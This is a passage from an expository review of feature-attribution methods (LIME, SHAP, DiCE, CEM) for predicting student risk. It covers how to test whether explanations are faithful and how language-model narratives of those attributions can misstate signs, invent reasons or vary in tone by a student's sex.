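They then explained the predictions for 100 students per course, 50 who passed and 50 who failed. They chose students from across the range of predicted probabilities, so the sample included some confident but wrong predictions. Explaining every student's prediction would have taken too long, because the counterfactual methods needed about 30 minutes per student. The five methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, DiCE, CEM and PermutationSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by going through orderings of the features. They included two versions of SHAP as a check, since the two should agree.

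They did agree, but the other methods often differed. In the first of two signal-processing courses, the five methods' top-five lists contained 13 different features. LIME concentrated on a few features and ignored the first half of the course. CEM gave weight to behaviour in week 1. DiCE was close to SHAP, which surprised the researchers, who had expected LIME to be the closest.

When Swamy and colleagues plotted the average importance scores for all five courses and all five methods, the points clustered by method rather than by course. Two other measures, one comparing rankings and one comparing scores, showed the same pattern. The researchers concluded that the choice of method affected the scores much more than the model and the data did. If a university switched from LIME to SHAP, the reasons on its dashboards could change more than if it applied LIME to a different course.

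Some of the gap probably comes from the format of the explanations. LIME selects only a few features by design, and a short list will look different from a long one even if both put the same feature first. To compare the methods, the researchers also had to convert every explanation into importance scores between 0 and 1. This removed the signs from the LIME and SHAP values, and it removed what the counterfactuals are meant to show, which is what to change and by how much. In the course on microcontrollers, though, every method except LIME ranked the features similarly.

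### The check against the curriculum

Disagreement between the methods doesn't show which one is right. Swamy and colleagues tried to find out with the signal-processing course, whose instructor had given them a map of the prerequisites among the weekly skills. They trained new models to predict whether a student would score above average on the assignment in week 5 or week 9, and applied LIME, PermutationSHAP and CEM. They reasoned that if students need week 4 to understand week 5, behaviour in week 4 should matter to the prediction for week 5.

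For week 5, all three methods gave weight to features from week 4, such as the time between quiz attempts. For week 9, which builds on weeks 5 and 6, the link to the prerequisite weeks was much weaker. LIME highlighted weeks 7 to 9. PermutationSHAP gave somewhat more weight to quiz behaviour in week 6, and CEM found only one feature of medium importance in weeks 5 and 6.

The success in week 5 is weaker evidence than it looks, because week 4 is both a prerequisite for week 5 and the week immediately before it. A model that relied on recent behaviour and had no information about the curriculum would produce the same pattern in week 5 and fail in week 9, where the prerequisites come three and four weeks earlier. That is roughly what happened, and the researchers concluded that recent behaviour predicts performance better than older behaviour.

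They also acknowledge that the models may not have used the prerequisites, since the features recorded what students did, not how well they did it. In that case, a method that left out week 5 when explaining week 9 was faithful. To judge faithfulness, researchers have to test explanations against the model, for instance by deleting inputs.

### Later evidence

*Exploring the Relationship Between Feature Attribution Methods and Model Performance* (Silva, Silva and Nonato, 2024) suggests that attribution methods might disagree less as models improve. Silva and colleagues trained networks on two small sets of student records, saved copies throughout training, and applied nine attribution methods to every copy. The rank correlation between accuracy (measured by AUC) and agreement among the methods was above 0.8 in 87.5 per cent of comparisons on one dataset and 79 per cent on the other. They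 therefore advise using explanations only with models whose AUC is at least 0.8.

That advice is sensible, but it doesn't explain away the 2022 result, because those models were already accurate and the methods still disagreed. The test sets in the newer study had only about 40 and 20 students, and six of the nine methods were closely related, all using the network's gradients. Agreement may also have risen simply because a barely trained network has little structure for any method to find.

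The closest study to a replication is Lu, Rajendra and colleagues (2026), *Explainable Machine Learning for Student Performance Prediction*. They trained a recurrent network on records of 244 students in a university programming course to predict passing from up to 42 assessment scores, and explained its predictions with DiCE and a gradient-based version of SHAP. As scores arrived over the semester, each method's rankings became more stable, but the two methods agreed less with each other. By the end, almost no assessment had the same rank in both lists, and the rank correlation was about 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement.

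The first of these figures overstates the disagreement, because exact matches become rare as a list grows. Two random orderings of 42 items would match in about one position on average. The correlation doesn't have this problem, and 0.2 is low. Yet both methods ranked the same early homework (assignments 1 to 4 and 6) as the most influential across the class. It seems two methods can agree on a short list for the whole course while giving an individual student quite different reasons.

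### What the disagreement shows

One reaction to these studies is that at most one of the methods can be right. The invented student shows why this doesn't follow.

| Method | What it asks | Answer for the invented student |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, starting from no signs | How should the 60-point rise be shared out? | Late work 35, quiz marks 25 |
| LIME, favouring close cases | Which simple sum best imitates the model nearby? | Late work 44, quiz marks 34 |
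| DiCE, threshold 50 | Which small changes would remove the warning? | Either punctual work or better quiz marks |
| CEM, pertinent positive | Which signs are enough for the warning? | Late work and low quiz marks together |

Every answer is correct, but the methods answer different questions. That difference alone would make them disagree if a researcher turned their answers into rankings. SHAP and LIME would put late work first, while DiCE and CEM would produce a tie.

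*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes this a rule. Before reporting that two attribution methods disagree, researchers should check that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, treat missing features the same way, and use enough samples. Otherwise the methods are computing different quantities and should not be expected to match. By this standard, the only fair comparison in the 2022 study was between the two versions of SHAP, which agreed.

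This is the best reply to the study. It leaves the study as weak evidence that any of the methods misreports the model, but still strong evidence that a screen headed "Why is this student at risk?" is misleading, because the software answers one of several possible questions and the teacher can't see which. "Late work (35), low quiz marks (25)" looks like the only possible answer. A designer could instead put the specific question in the heading, such as "What separates this student from one with no warning signs?" or "What would remove this warning?"

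Not all disagreement is harmless. *XALIGN* (2026) points out that methods also diverge where the model has little data or behaves erratically, and recommends looking more closely when methods disagree before acting on a prediction. If two runs of the same method with the same settings give a student different reasons, the difference cannot be excused on the grounds that the runs answer different questions.

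### Influence on a prediction and cause of an outcome

Even if a method has passed every test and late work did raise the model's output by 50 points for this student, this does not show that handing work in on time would help the student pass.

The model learned from past students that late work and failing go together, which could be true for many reasons. Perhaps this student works night shifts, which make the assignments late and leave no time to study. If the teacher grants extensions, the gradebook stops recording late work and the model's estimate of the chance that the student will fail drops from 70 to 20 per cent. But the student still works nights and may be just as likely to fail.

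The opposite mistake is also possible. Videos get a Shapley value of 0 (in the first two rows of the earlier table), and no counterfactual mentions them. But watching the videos may be what raises a student's quiz marks. The model doesn't need video data because it already has the marks. A teacher who read the 0 as "videos don't matter" might not advise students to watch them, though that could be the most useful advice available.

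Counterfactuals are especially easy to misread because they look like advice. Mothilal and colleagues found that DiCE, applied to a model that predicts income, included getting married among the changes that would lead to higher earnings, presumably because the model had learned that married people in the data earned more. They also note that changing features independently can produce impossible suggestions, such as gaining a degree while getting younger, and they propose filtering out changes that break known causal rules. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) stresses that methods like DiCE draw their counterfactuals from the trained model. A causal counterfactual would require a separate account of how study habits, marks and results affect one another.

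*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies how equally accurate models can have different explanations. If the students with late work were exactly those who watched few videos, a model that used videos instead of late work would make the same predictions for those students. With a baseline of no warning signs, SHAP would then attribute the 35 points to videos. Each explanation would be faithful to its own model, but the teacher couldn't determine what to do from either one.

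Agreement between SHAP and DiCE doesn't show that early homework decides who passes. Lu and colleagues warn that both methods may choose it because of patterns in the data. Their training procedure may also have contributed, because they trained the network on partial records, in which the first assignments nearly always appear and the last ones seldom do. This gave the network more opportunity to learn to rely on early scores.

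*Position* (2026) argues that explanation methods need explicit causal assumptions and risk being unreliable without them. That seems too strong for a developer who only wants to know which inputs a model uses, but about right for a teacher deciding how to help. *Towards Real Interpretability of Student Success Prediction* similarly treats LIME as a first step for student data and minimal counterfactuals as a second, with a third that requires causal reasoning and theory from social science. The most direct way to learn whether extensions help is to offer them to some students at random and compare how many in each group pass. Without such evidence, a screen can truthfully show the invented student the message "If your work had been on time, the model would have estimated your risk at 20 per cent," but this doesn't establish that handing in the next assignment on time will make failure less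 likely.

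## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

A developer can check the sentence "If your work had been on time, the model would have estimated your risk at 20 per cent" by changing one entry in the record and rerunning the model. Most screens give a vaguer explanation, such as a list with late work first and low quiz marks second, which no single run of the model can confirm. Researchers have therefore worked out what should happen to the model's output, or to the explanation itself, if the list is right.

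### Removing and keeping the named features

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that classify text, defined two measures that are now widely used. *Comprehensiveness* is the model's output for the original record minus its output for the record without the features that the explanation names. Higher is better, because removing what the model relied on should lower the output. *Sufficiency* is the original output minus the output for a record that contains only the named features. Lower is better, because the output should barely change if those features are enough. The name is confusing because a high score means that the features are insufficient.

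For the invented student at 70 per cent, removing a sign means giving the student the value of someone without it.

| Explanation names | Risk without the named signs | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Risk with only the named signs | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late work | 20 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Low quiz marks | 30 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Few videos | 70 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
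| Late work and low quiz marks | 10 | 60 | 70 | 0 |

Longer lists tend to score better on both measures, and a list of every feature gets the best possible score here, so testers should compare lists of equal length. They also need to compare scores with those from random removal. A sign picked at random scores 30 on comprehensiveness and 50 on sufficiency on average, so late work does better than chance on both and videos do worse.

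In DeYoung and colleagues' test on film reviews, removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's probability by an average of 19 points, against 6 points for random words. Removing the words with the highest attention weights lowered it by 13 points. Attention was therefore less faithful than LIME on this measure, although it was more plausible because it more closely matched the words that human annotators had marked.

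Both measures also work on tabular data. *CID* (2025) used them to compare SHAP, LIME and DiCE on medical datasets. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) removed sentences step by step to test explanations of automated scores for teaching. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) removed the top five SHAP features from models that predict how goods are shipped. Removing these features changed the predicted probabilities by 18.3 points on average, while removing five random features changed them by 4.7.

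### When the measures disagree

The two measures can rank explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a different model gives 10 per cent for late work alone, 50 for late work with few videos, 30 for low quiz marks alone or with few videos, and 70 for all three signs. An explanation that names late work scores 40 on comprehensiveness and one that names low quiz marks scores 20, so the first looks better. On sufficiency, where a lower score is better, they score 60 and 40, so the second looks better.

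Both measures check only which features an attribution puts first, not the numbers it gives them. SHAP gave the invented student's late work and quiz marks 35 and 25 points, while LIME gave them 44 and 34. Both put late work first, so their scores are identical. A third measure, *infidelity*, compares the numbers with the model. The tester changes the record, adds up the attributions of whatever changed, and squares the gap between that sum and the actual change in output. A lower score is better. When the tester removes one of the two signs, the gap is 6 points for LIME and 15 for SHAP. When both are removed, it is 18 points for LIME and zero for SHAP.

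*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proved that any two of these three measures can reverse each other's rankings. It concludes that testers have to justify their choice of measure by what the explanation claims and how people will use it, rather than treat the choice as a neutral technical decision. That seems right, because a teacher trying to fix one problem at a time needs numbers that hold for single changes, and LIME's are closer for this student.

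### Near-identical students

To test stability, a developer makes a change that should hardly matter, such as lowering a quiz average from 85 to 84, and compares the explanations from before and after. The developer can calculate a rank correlation or count the features that appear in both top-five lists.

Methods that work by sampling can also give different answers for the same record, so the developer should first explain the unchanged record several times to measure this variation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) used this kind of baseline to judge how much SHAP and LIME explanations shifted after exact ages were rounded into bands. SHAP values added up to the prediction almost perfectly in all 3,240 of its explanations, but this is no evidence of stability because the method forces them to.

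A faithful explanation has to change when the model's output changes abruptly, so a stability test is fairest when it compares students with nearly equal outputs. Even then, a good score alone is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful. A screen that told every student "You watch too few videos" would be perfectly stable, even though that explanation would always be wrong for the invented model.

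### Scrambled weights and planted rules

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a simple check for explanations of neural networks. The tester replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and runs the explanation method again. This erases what the network learned, so the explanations should change. In the paper's tests on image classifiers, two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, highlighted almost the same parts of each picture as before. Their output resembled that of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

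In a second version, the tester shuffles the correct answers in the training data, trains a new model on the shuffled data, and compares its explanations with those of the original model. This version also works for decision trees, which have no weights to scramble.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the results depend on the data and the task, and showed that Guided Backpropagation passes on a redesigned task. A failure is therefore weak grounds for rejecting a method everywhere, and a pass is weak evidence that the method is faithful, because an explanation can change when the model is scrambled and still be wrong. LIME and KernelSHAP work only from the model's outputs, so their explanations would normally change when the model is scrambled. In educational software, the check is probably most useful when applied to the whole screen. If the sentences under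 "Why is this student at risk?" stay the same after the developer scrambles the model, they come from something other than the model, perhaps a template.

The most direct test is to build a model whose reasons are known. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes how to do this with real data. In an educational version, a developer would take past students' records, label each one "pass" or "fail" by tossing a coin, and add a column, such as a room code, that is 1 for every "fail" and 0 for every "pass". Nothing else in the records can predict a coin toss, so a model that is nearly always right about new records must be using the room code. A faithful explanation should give that column nearly all the credit.

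Zhou and colleagues planted marks such as watermarks in photographs of birds. SHAP did best of the five methods they tried, but it assigned only 69 per cent of the credit on average to the marked areas, which covered about 40 per cent of the picture. In a test on text, they made the words "a" and "the" the only clue to the right answer. The model was over 97 per cent accurate, yet these words received only 8.6 per cent of its total attention weight, barely more than their 7.9 per cent share of the text.

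The coin toss matters because a model may not use a planted clue if it can get the right answer another way. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, similarly separate the features that determine an outcome from those a model uses. They built artificial images, tables and time series to check which features a model uses, and found significant limitations in nine common explanation methods.

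Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" that tests the explanation method on a planted rule before it is used on the real model. A method that fails has a serious problem, but passing shows only that it can find a single dominant feature, which is easier than explaining a risk model with 40 interacting features.

### Asking people to predict the model

Pinto and Paquette designed a questionnaire to test explanations of a neural network that detects "gaming the system", in which students exploit a tutoring program's hints and feedback to get answers without learning. Participants see the patterns the network has learned, then predict whether it will flag a sequence of five student actions or choose the one change that would reverse its decision. Researchers use similar prediction tests for language models that explain their own answers.

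Pinto and Paquette argue that participants can succeed only if the explanation is faithful and they understand it. Low scores are harder to interpret because the explanation could be either unfaithful or confusing. Participants might also match patterns correctly without knowing what the model is for.

### How deletion can mislead

Removing features, like masking them for SHAP, can create student records unlike any in the data. If a model uses both the number of late assignments and the average delay, setting the first to zero may leave a record with no late assignments and an average delay of six days. The model's output could drop merely because the record is unrealistic.

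Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, blanked out a random 90 per cent of the pixels in photographs, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 77 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A new classifier trained on the damaged photographs reached 64 per cent, so most of the fall had happened because the first classifier had not been trained on such pictures. Their method, *remove and retrain* (ROAR), deletes the features an explanation ranks highest from every record, trains a new model and measures how far accuracy falls.

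Retraining has a drawback, because it tests a new model and the school uses the old one. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that if the old model's output falls after a deletion, the deletion did cause the fall. They argue, however, that outputs for unfamiliar records depend partly on chance factors, such as the random numbers that training started from, which nobody expects an explanation to reflect. They propose training the original model on extra copies of the data with features missing, so that the test records are familiar to it. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six text datasets. The method looks like the best solution for a developer, but a school can't apply it to software it has bought.

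Correlated features cause a different problem, because a model can use one in place of another. If the same students hand in work late and skip videos, a model retrained without late work can rely on skipped videos instead and lose almost no accuracy. The test would then suggest that late work never mattered. Removing related features as a group avoids this. A similar failure can occur without retraining if a model predicts a 70 per cent risk for students with late work, low quiz marks or both. For a student with both, removing either sign leaves the prediction unchanged, so each scores 0 on comprehensiveness. A sufficiency test detects this case because either sign alone keeps the risk at 70 per cent, so it helps to run both tests.

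Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a deeper flaw in retraining. Suppose late work alone determines who fails, but a badly trained model relies on videos. A faithful explanation would list videos and score badly, because a new model trained without them predicts failure just as well. An explanation that listed late work regardless of the model would score perfectly. Song and colleagues proved a version of this and showed a related effect on image classifiers. Blurring an explanation can't add information about the model, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Student records don't have the spatial structure that makes blurring work, so the size of the bias there is unknown.

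Results also depend on what replaces a deleted value. Take again the class in which half the students have all three signs and half have none, and remove the invented student's late work:

- With the value of a student who has no signs, the risk falls from 70 to 20, and comprehensiveness is 50.
- With the value of a random classmate, the risk averages 45, and comprehensiveness is 25.
- With the value of a classmate who matches the student on the other two signs, the risk stays at 70, and comprehensiveness is 0.

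The third replacement is the most realistic, but it hides the model's most important input. Realistic values are still worth trying, because a result that also holds with them is more convincing. In the freight study, the gap between SHAP's top five features and random ones remained (19.3 points against 5.9) when every yes-or-no feature was kept at either 0 or 1. Testers should say which replacement they used and report more than one if they can.

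### The 2026 knowledge-tracing study

*Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, published in September 2026, tested explanations of models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. The data came from ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform. The 2012 set has 2.6 million answers from 18,022 students, and the 2009 set has 241,212 answers from 2,062 students.

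The main model, XGBoost, adds up the outputs of up to 300 decision trees. It used 13 features, including problem difficulty, the student's earlier accuracy, response times and the time since the student last practised the skill. The explanations came from TreeSHAP, which calculates exact Shapley values for decision trees.

XGBoost had an AUC of 0.777 on the 2012 data and 0.786 on the 2009 data, while the best of four neural networks scored 0.700 and 0.720, but the networks had received less information. When the researchers limited XGBoost to information derived from each student's skills and right or wrong answers, it scored 0.697 and 0.717, so they withdrew an earlier claim that XGBoost was the better kind of model. One of the 13 features, the response time for the current question, isn't known until the student has answered. Without it, XGBoost scored 0.771 and 0.775.

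To test stability, the researchers retrained XGBoost on five random splits of the students, with three random seeds, and compared the resulting feature rankings. The average rank correlation between splits was at least 0.99. Two ways of handling missing features, one closer to the data and one closer to the model, produced rankings that correlated at 0.989 in 2012 and 0.996 in 2009. These correlations are high, but the splits shared many students and each ranking was an average over thousands of answers. The correlations don't measure whether two similar students would get similar reasons.

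To test faithfulness, the researchers removed the top-ranked features, retrained the model and measured its AUC on students it had not seen. A lower AUC indicates a more faithful ranking. The table includes permutation importance, an older method that shuffles one feature's values and measures how much worse the predictions become.

| Features removed | 2012: TreeSHAP | 2012: permutation | 2012: random | 2009: TreeSHAP | 2009: permutation | 2009: random |
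|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.780 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.711 | 0.757 | 0.739 | 0.739 | 0.772 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.750 | 0.693 | 0.705 | 0.762 |
| 7 | 0.632 | 0.586 | 0.708 | 0.627 | 0.630 | 0.730 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.688 | 0.594 | 0.598 | 0.710 |

TreeSHAP beat random removal every time. With one feature removed, the gap was only about twice the usual variation between random draws, so the larger removals are better evidence. Permutation importance did about as well as TreeSHAP, and a third ranking, based on how XGBoost builds its trees, mostly did too. The researchers conclude that a reasonable ranking beats chance and that TreeSHAP is not uniquely faithful. Song and colleagues' objection also applies, because this test can't fully separate the features the model used from those that carry information about the answers.

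The study's most persuasive argument for testing comes from an error in an early version. The researchers calculated each skill's difficulty in a way that accidentally revealed the answer the model was supposed to predict. That feature took about 36 per cent of the total importance, and AUC on unseen students fell from about 0.77 to 0.63. The researchers found the error because the removal test failed.

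The 2009 data had a separate fault. It listed an answer several times if the question involved several skills, so a student's "recent accuracy" could include the very answer the model was trying to predict. The researchers found this by checking each feature on its own. Recent accuracy ranked first of the 13 features before the repair and fifth afterwards. Before the repair, removing more features had also sometimes made the model better. The researchers withdrew their finding that the timing of practice dominated in 2009 and the advice on spaced review they had based on it.

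The researchers recommend auditing explanations for stability and faithfulness before anyone relies on them. They also want tests on other platforms and on later groups of students, and controlled trials of whether acting on the explanations helps. Their results cover only rankings for whole datasets. They include explanations for three individual students as illustrations, and say such explanations need separate testing before instructors see them. The lack of testing for individual students is the study's largest gap, since a teacher usually looks at one student at a time.

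### A protocol

These checks require running the model on altered records. A school can ask the vendor for a test account with fictional students, which is enough for the first five steps, while the sixth is for developers.

1. Write down exactly what the screen claims, and choose replacement values that occur in real records. Pick about 100 students, including some close to the warning threshold and some whose predictions turned out wrong.
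2. Explain each record twice without changing it. If the reasons differ, the method is too noisy to use as it stands, and the developer should increase the number of samples it takes.
3. Remove the named features, rerun the model, and compare the change with that from removing the same number of random features. A much larger change is evidence that the model relies on the named features. If the change is no larger, remove closely related features together. If that makes no difference either, the explanation is probably unfaithful.
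4. Keep only the named features. If the output stays close to the original, the list is enough to account for it. If it moves a long way, the screen omits something important and should tell readers that the list is incomplete.
5. Make small changes to each record. If the reasons change but the output doesn't, teachers shouldn't rely on the order of the reasons. If both change sharply, the student is probably near a cut-off in the model, which the teacher would want to know.
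6. Plant a rule using coin-toss labels, then scramble the real model. A method that misses the planted rule needs fixing or replacing before its other results mean much. Reasons that survive the scrambling don't come from the model.

A pass applies only to the version of the model tested, so steps 2 to 5 need repeating whenever the vendor retrains it.

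## Turning scores into sentences with a language model

The explanations tested so far are lists of features and numbers, and many students and teachers won't know how to interpret "late work: +35". Some developers therefore pass the list to a language model, which turns it into a *narrative*, a short explanation in ordinary prose.

A prediction model first estimates the student's risk, and a method such as SHAP computes the attributions. Software then puts the attributions into a prompt, together with the student's data, averages for other students, and instructions about length and content. Finally, a language model writes the narrative using the prompt and whatever it learned about students and schools in training, without access to the prediction model's workings.

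A narrative is faithful only if it matches the attributions and the attributions match the model. Checking the narrative against the attributions doesn't test whether the attributions match the model. One version of SHAP gave the invented student's late work, low quiz marks and few videos 10 points each, although the model ignores videos. A narrative that gave all three equal weight would match the attributions perfectly but misreport the model. If the language model left out the videos by mistake, the narrative would describe the model more accurately.

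Most research on narratives tests only the first match, between the narrative and the table. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, acknowledge that they assume the SHAP table is correct. Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, show why this assumption matters. They trained a small language model to estimate how much a student would benefit from a course and to explain the estimate. In simulations with known true effects, they trained it on either those effects or an ordinary machine-learning model's noisier estimates. The quality of the narratives did not depend on the quality of the numbers, and the language model repeated the noisy model's errors in fluent, confident prose. Pan and colleagues varied the accuracy of the estimates, not the explanation method, but checking a narrative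 against a table can't detect errors in the table from either source.

### iLLuMinaTE

Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024) built such a pipeline, *iLLuMinaTE*, for three online courses. A neural network used a student's first five weeks of activity to predict whether they would pass. One of three methods then explained the prediction: LIME, CEM, or MC-LIME, which looks for the smallest set of LIME's features that, if changed, would reverse the prediction. In response to one prompt, a language model selected the reasons worth giving and wrote a report. In response to a second, it condensed the report into brief feedback on the student's goal, current progress and next steps.

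The researchers wrote eight versions of the selection prompt. One was a plain instruction to reason step by step, and the others followed theories of explanation from philosophy and social science. One theory is that people explain an event by what was abnormal about it, so in that version the researchers told the language model to prefer causes that were unusual, recent and within the student's control. Another is that a good explanation fills a gap in the listener's knowledge, so in that version they asked for causes the student didn't already know about.

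These are sensible rules for conversation, but they can conflict with faithfulness. The invented student surely knows the work was late, so under the second prompt a language model might write only about quiz marks, even though late work has the larger attribution.

The project produced 21,915 texts, covering 315 students, three explanation methods, three language models and eight prompts. Swamy and colleagues measured how well the texts followed instructions, how readable they were, and whether students preferred them. They scored instruction-following with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text used the model's prediction correctly. Experts answered the questions for a sample of the texts, and GPT-4o, which agreed with the experts about 95 per cent of the time, answered them for the rest. Average scores were at least 0.82 for every combination of prompt and explanation method.

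The question closest to faithfulness was whether the analysis relied solely on the explanation method's results. The answer was yes for at least 92 per cent of texts from seven of the prompts, but for only 45 to 65 per cent from a basic prompt to contrast what happened with what could have happened. A "yes" also applies to the whole text, so it doesn't establish that each reason has the right direction or importance. Overall scores hardly depended on which explanation method supplied the reasons, although in Swamy's earlier comparison LIME and CEM often gave different reasons for the same student. High scores therefore can't show that the reasons are the model's.

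For the preference study, the researchers recruited 114 university students through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and told them that the explanations concerned their own performance in three courses. The predictions came from the course data, so the students were judging hypothetical results and couldn't compare the reasons with what they remembered doing. The students preferred iLLuMinaTE's texts 89.52 per cent of the time, but three of the four explanations in each comparison came from iLLuMinaTE, so someone choosing at random would have picked one 75 per cent of the time. The ratings support a real but more modest preference. On a scale from 1 to 5, students gave the contrastive texts 4.18 for usefulness and the ordinary explanations 3.59.

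Participants also chose an action for the following week, such as studying more regularly. The researchers then increased the values of the matching features in the data and reran a prediction model. Average predicted performance rose by 13.5 to 20.7 per cent, depending on the explanation method. They describe this as improved student performance, but only the predictions improved, and nobody tested whether the actions would help a student learn.

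Teachers seem to like such texts too. Deriyeva and Paassen (2025), in *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard*, showed 12 university educators an open learner model for simulated students. The educators were 1.34 standard deviations more satisfied with a language model's explanations of the skill estimates than with human teachers' explanations. The study did not measure whether either kind of explanation was faithful.

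A highly rated narrative may not be useful. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested a kind of narrative that had scored well for quality, using forecasts of household energy use. Language models stood in for human judges. In one task, they had to estimate how far off a forecast was. They were right 41.7 per cent of the time with the SHAP values and the model's accuracy figures, and 39.2 per cent when they also had a narrative. Across five tasks, narratives never improved accuracy, but they raised the judges' confidence. Because the judges were language models, this is only weak evidence about teachers, but it is a good reason to run the same experiment with teachers.

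### Value, sign and rank accuracy

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues proposed three measures of whether a narrative matches its attributions:

- *Value accuracy* is the share of feature values in the narrative that match the student's record, such as "two absences".
- *Sign accuracy* is the share of features to which the narrative gives the right direction, raising or lowering the prediction.
- *Rank accuracy* is the share of features that the narrative puts in the right place in the order of importance.

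Suppose the invented student reads: "Your low quiz marks were the main reason for this warning. Your late work also raised your risk." SHAP gave 35 points to late work and 25 to quiz marks. Both values are right, since the student did have low marks and late work, and both signs are right, since each feature raised the risk. But the explanation puts quiz marks ahead of late work, so both ranks are wrong and rank accuracy is zero. One swap always counts as two errors, which makes low rank scores look worse than they are.

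A narrative can also score perfectly and still mislead. "Your late work, which shows that you struggle to manage your time, raised your risk most" has the right value, sign and rank, but if the work was late because the student was in hospital, the claim about time management is false. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call such additions *assumptions* and judge them by their plausibility, because they can't be checked against the SHAP table. Their prompt asked for assumptions because they make the text read like an explanation rather than a list.

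To score narratives automatically, the researchers had a second language model read each one and fill in a form with the values, signs and ranks it found. Ordinary code then compared the form with the SHAP table. In a trial, this procedure flagged all 60 narratives generated from scrambled tables and wrongly flagged one of 53 correct narratives by human writers. The human writers' sign accuracy was about 97 per cent, roughly the same as that of the four language models in the study.

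The language models did much worse when the attributions contradicted common sense. The researchers reversed the signs in the SHAP tables, so a table might show past failures *raising* a student's chance of passing. A faithful narration would have kept the reversed signs, but the language models restored between 15 and 31 per cent of them to their original direction. In the student data, they most often changed the sign for past failures.

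It is a serious problem if a language model "corrects" the sign of a score when turning it into a sentence. An odd reason can be the first evidence of a faulty model, and the change hides that evidence by giving the teacher a reason that seems normal.

### Explanations for 100 students

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (November 2026), Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens found the same problem with unaltered attributions. They compared narratives by five language models in credit, employment, law school admissions and secondary education. The secondary-school data covered 649 students taking Portuguese. A model made of many decision trees predicted who would fail the final year, and the researchers imagined that the school would assign those at risk to remedial classes. They explained the predictions for 100 students flagged as at risk.

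Each prompt contained the student's data, the predicted risk, the threshold for a warning, and the three features with the largest SHAP values. It also included the student's sex, age and health, along with a statement that the prediction model had not used them.

| Language model | Value accuracy (%) | Sign accuracy (%) | Rank accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.9 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
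| GPT-4.1 | 99.5 | 91.7 | 93.7 |
| Mistral Large | 95.3 | 88.0 | 83.3 |
| Ministral 14B | 93.5 | 72.1 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.0 | 71.0 | 57.3 |

The smaller, cheaper models copied values almost as well as the others but often got directions wrong. Across all four datasets, 86 per cent of the sign errors presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these errors *plausible falsehoods*. The two smallest models made them on more than half of the favourable features, compared with 3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

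A third of the flagged students had no unfavourable feature among their top three. For some of them, Mistral Large and Ministral 14B produced a reason anyway. For example, students who had never failed a class read that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

The low threshold probably explains why this situation was so common. The researchers flagged students at a predicted risk of only 10 per cent, which gave them enough cases for their statistics but meant flagging 100 of the 130 students in the test set. SHAP values don't depend on the threshold. If SHAP's starting value were 40 per cent and a student's risk 15 per cent, the features would have lowered the risk by 25 points overall, yet the student would still get a warning. The honest explanation would be that the school warns almost everyone. The researchers included both numbers needed for that explanation in the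 prompt, but they also asked which features had driven the prediction and why.

A school that warned only students at 50 per cent or more would probably have fewer such cases, and its narratives might contain fewer false reasons. But a school worried about missing students might well choose a low threshold, and would then face the same problem.

Some narratives cited health, which the prediction model had never used. GPT-4o mini mentioned it for 28 per cent of the students in poorer health and 2 per cent of the others, and nearly half of these mentions described it as affecting the outcome. When the researchers changed the health entry, and nothing else, to "bad" for students in good health, the share of their narratives that mentioned health rose from 2 to 44 per cent. A student who reads such a narrative gets a false and personal reason for the prediction, and may reasonably conclude that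 the school is using medical information to predict failure.

The tone of the narratives also differed between boys and girls. The researchers counted positive and negative words and scored each narrative from −1 (all negative) to 1 (all positive). GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys. When the researchers relabelled the girls as boys, the girls' average fell to 0.36, so the difference came from the label rather than the girls' records. The difference is small. Roughly 72 of every 100 scored words were positive for girls, compared with 68 or 69 for boys, and the study didn't test whether readers would notice. Still, a school has no good reason to accept a difference caused by one line in a prompt.

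Deleting that line is an easy remedy, and when the researchers withheld sex, the difference in tone disappeared. When they withheld health, mentions of it almost disappeared. The false reasons remained, however, because they came from other features. Students in poorer health more often had only favourable top features, so their narratives were less accurate even with health hidden. Ministral 14B's sign accuracy was 56 per cent for them and 75 per cent for students in better health. Fixing these errors requires a more faithful language model or a check on what it writes.

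### Checking and rewriting

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) argues for a separate check after finding that a credit-risk pipeline, built as the literature recommends, failed a minimal faithfulness test. It points out that because readers prefer prose to tables of attributions, a wrong narrative is worse than a wrong table.

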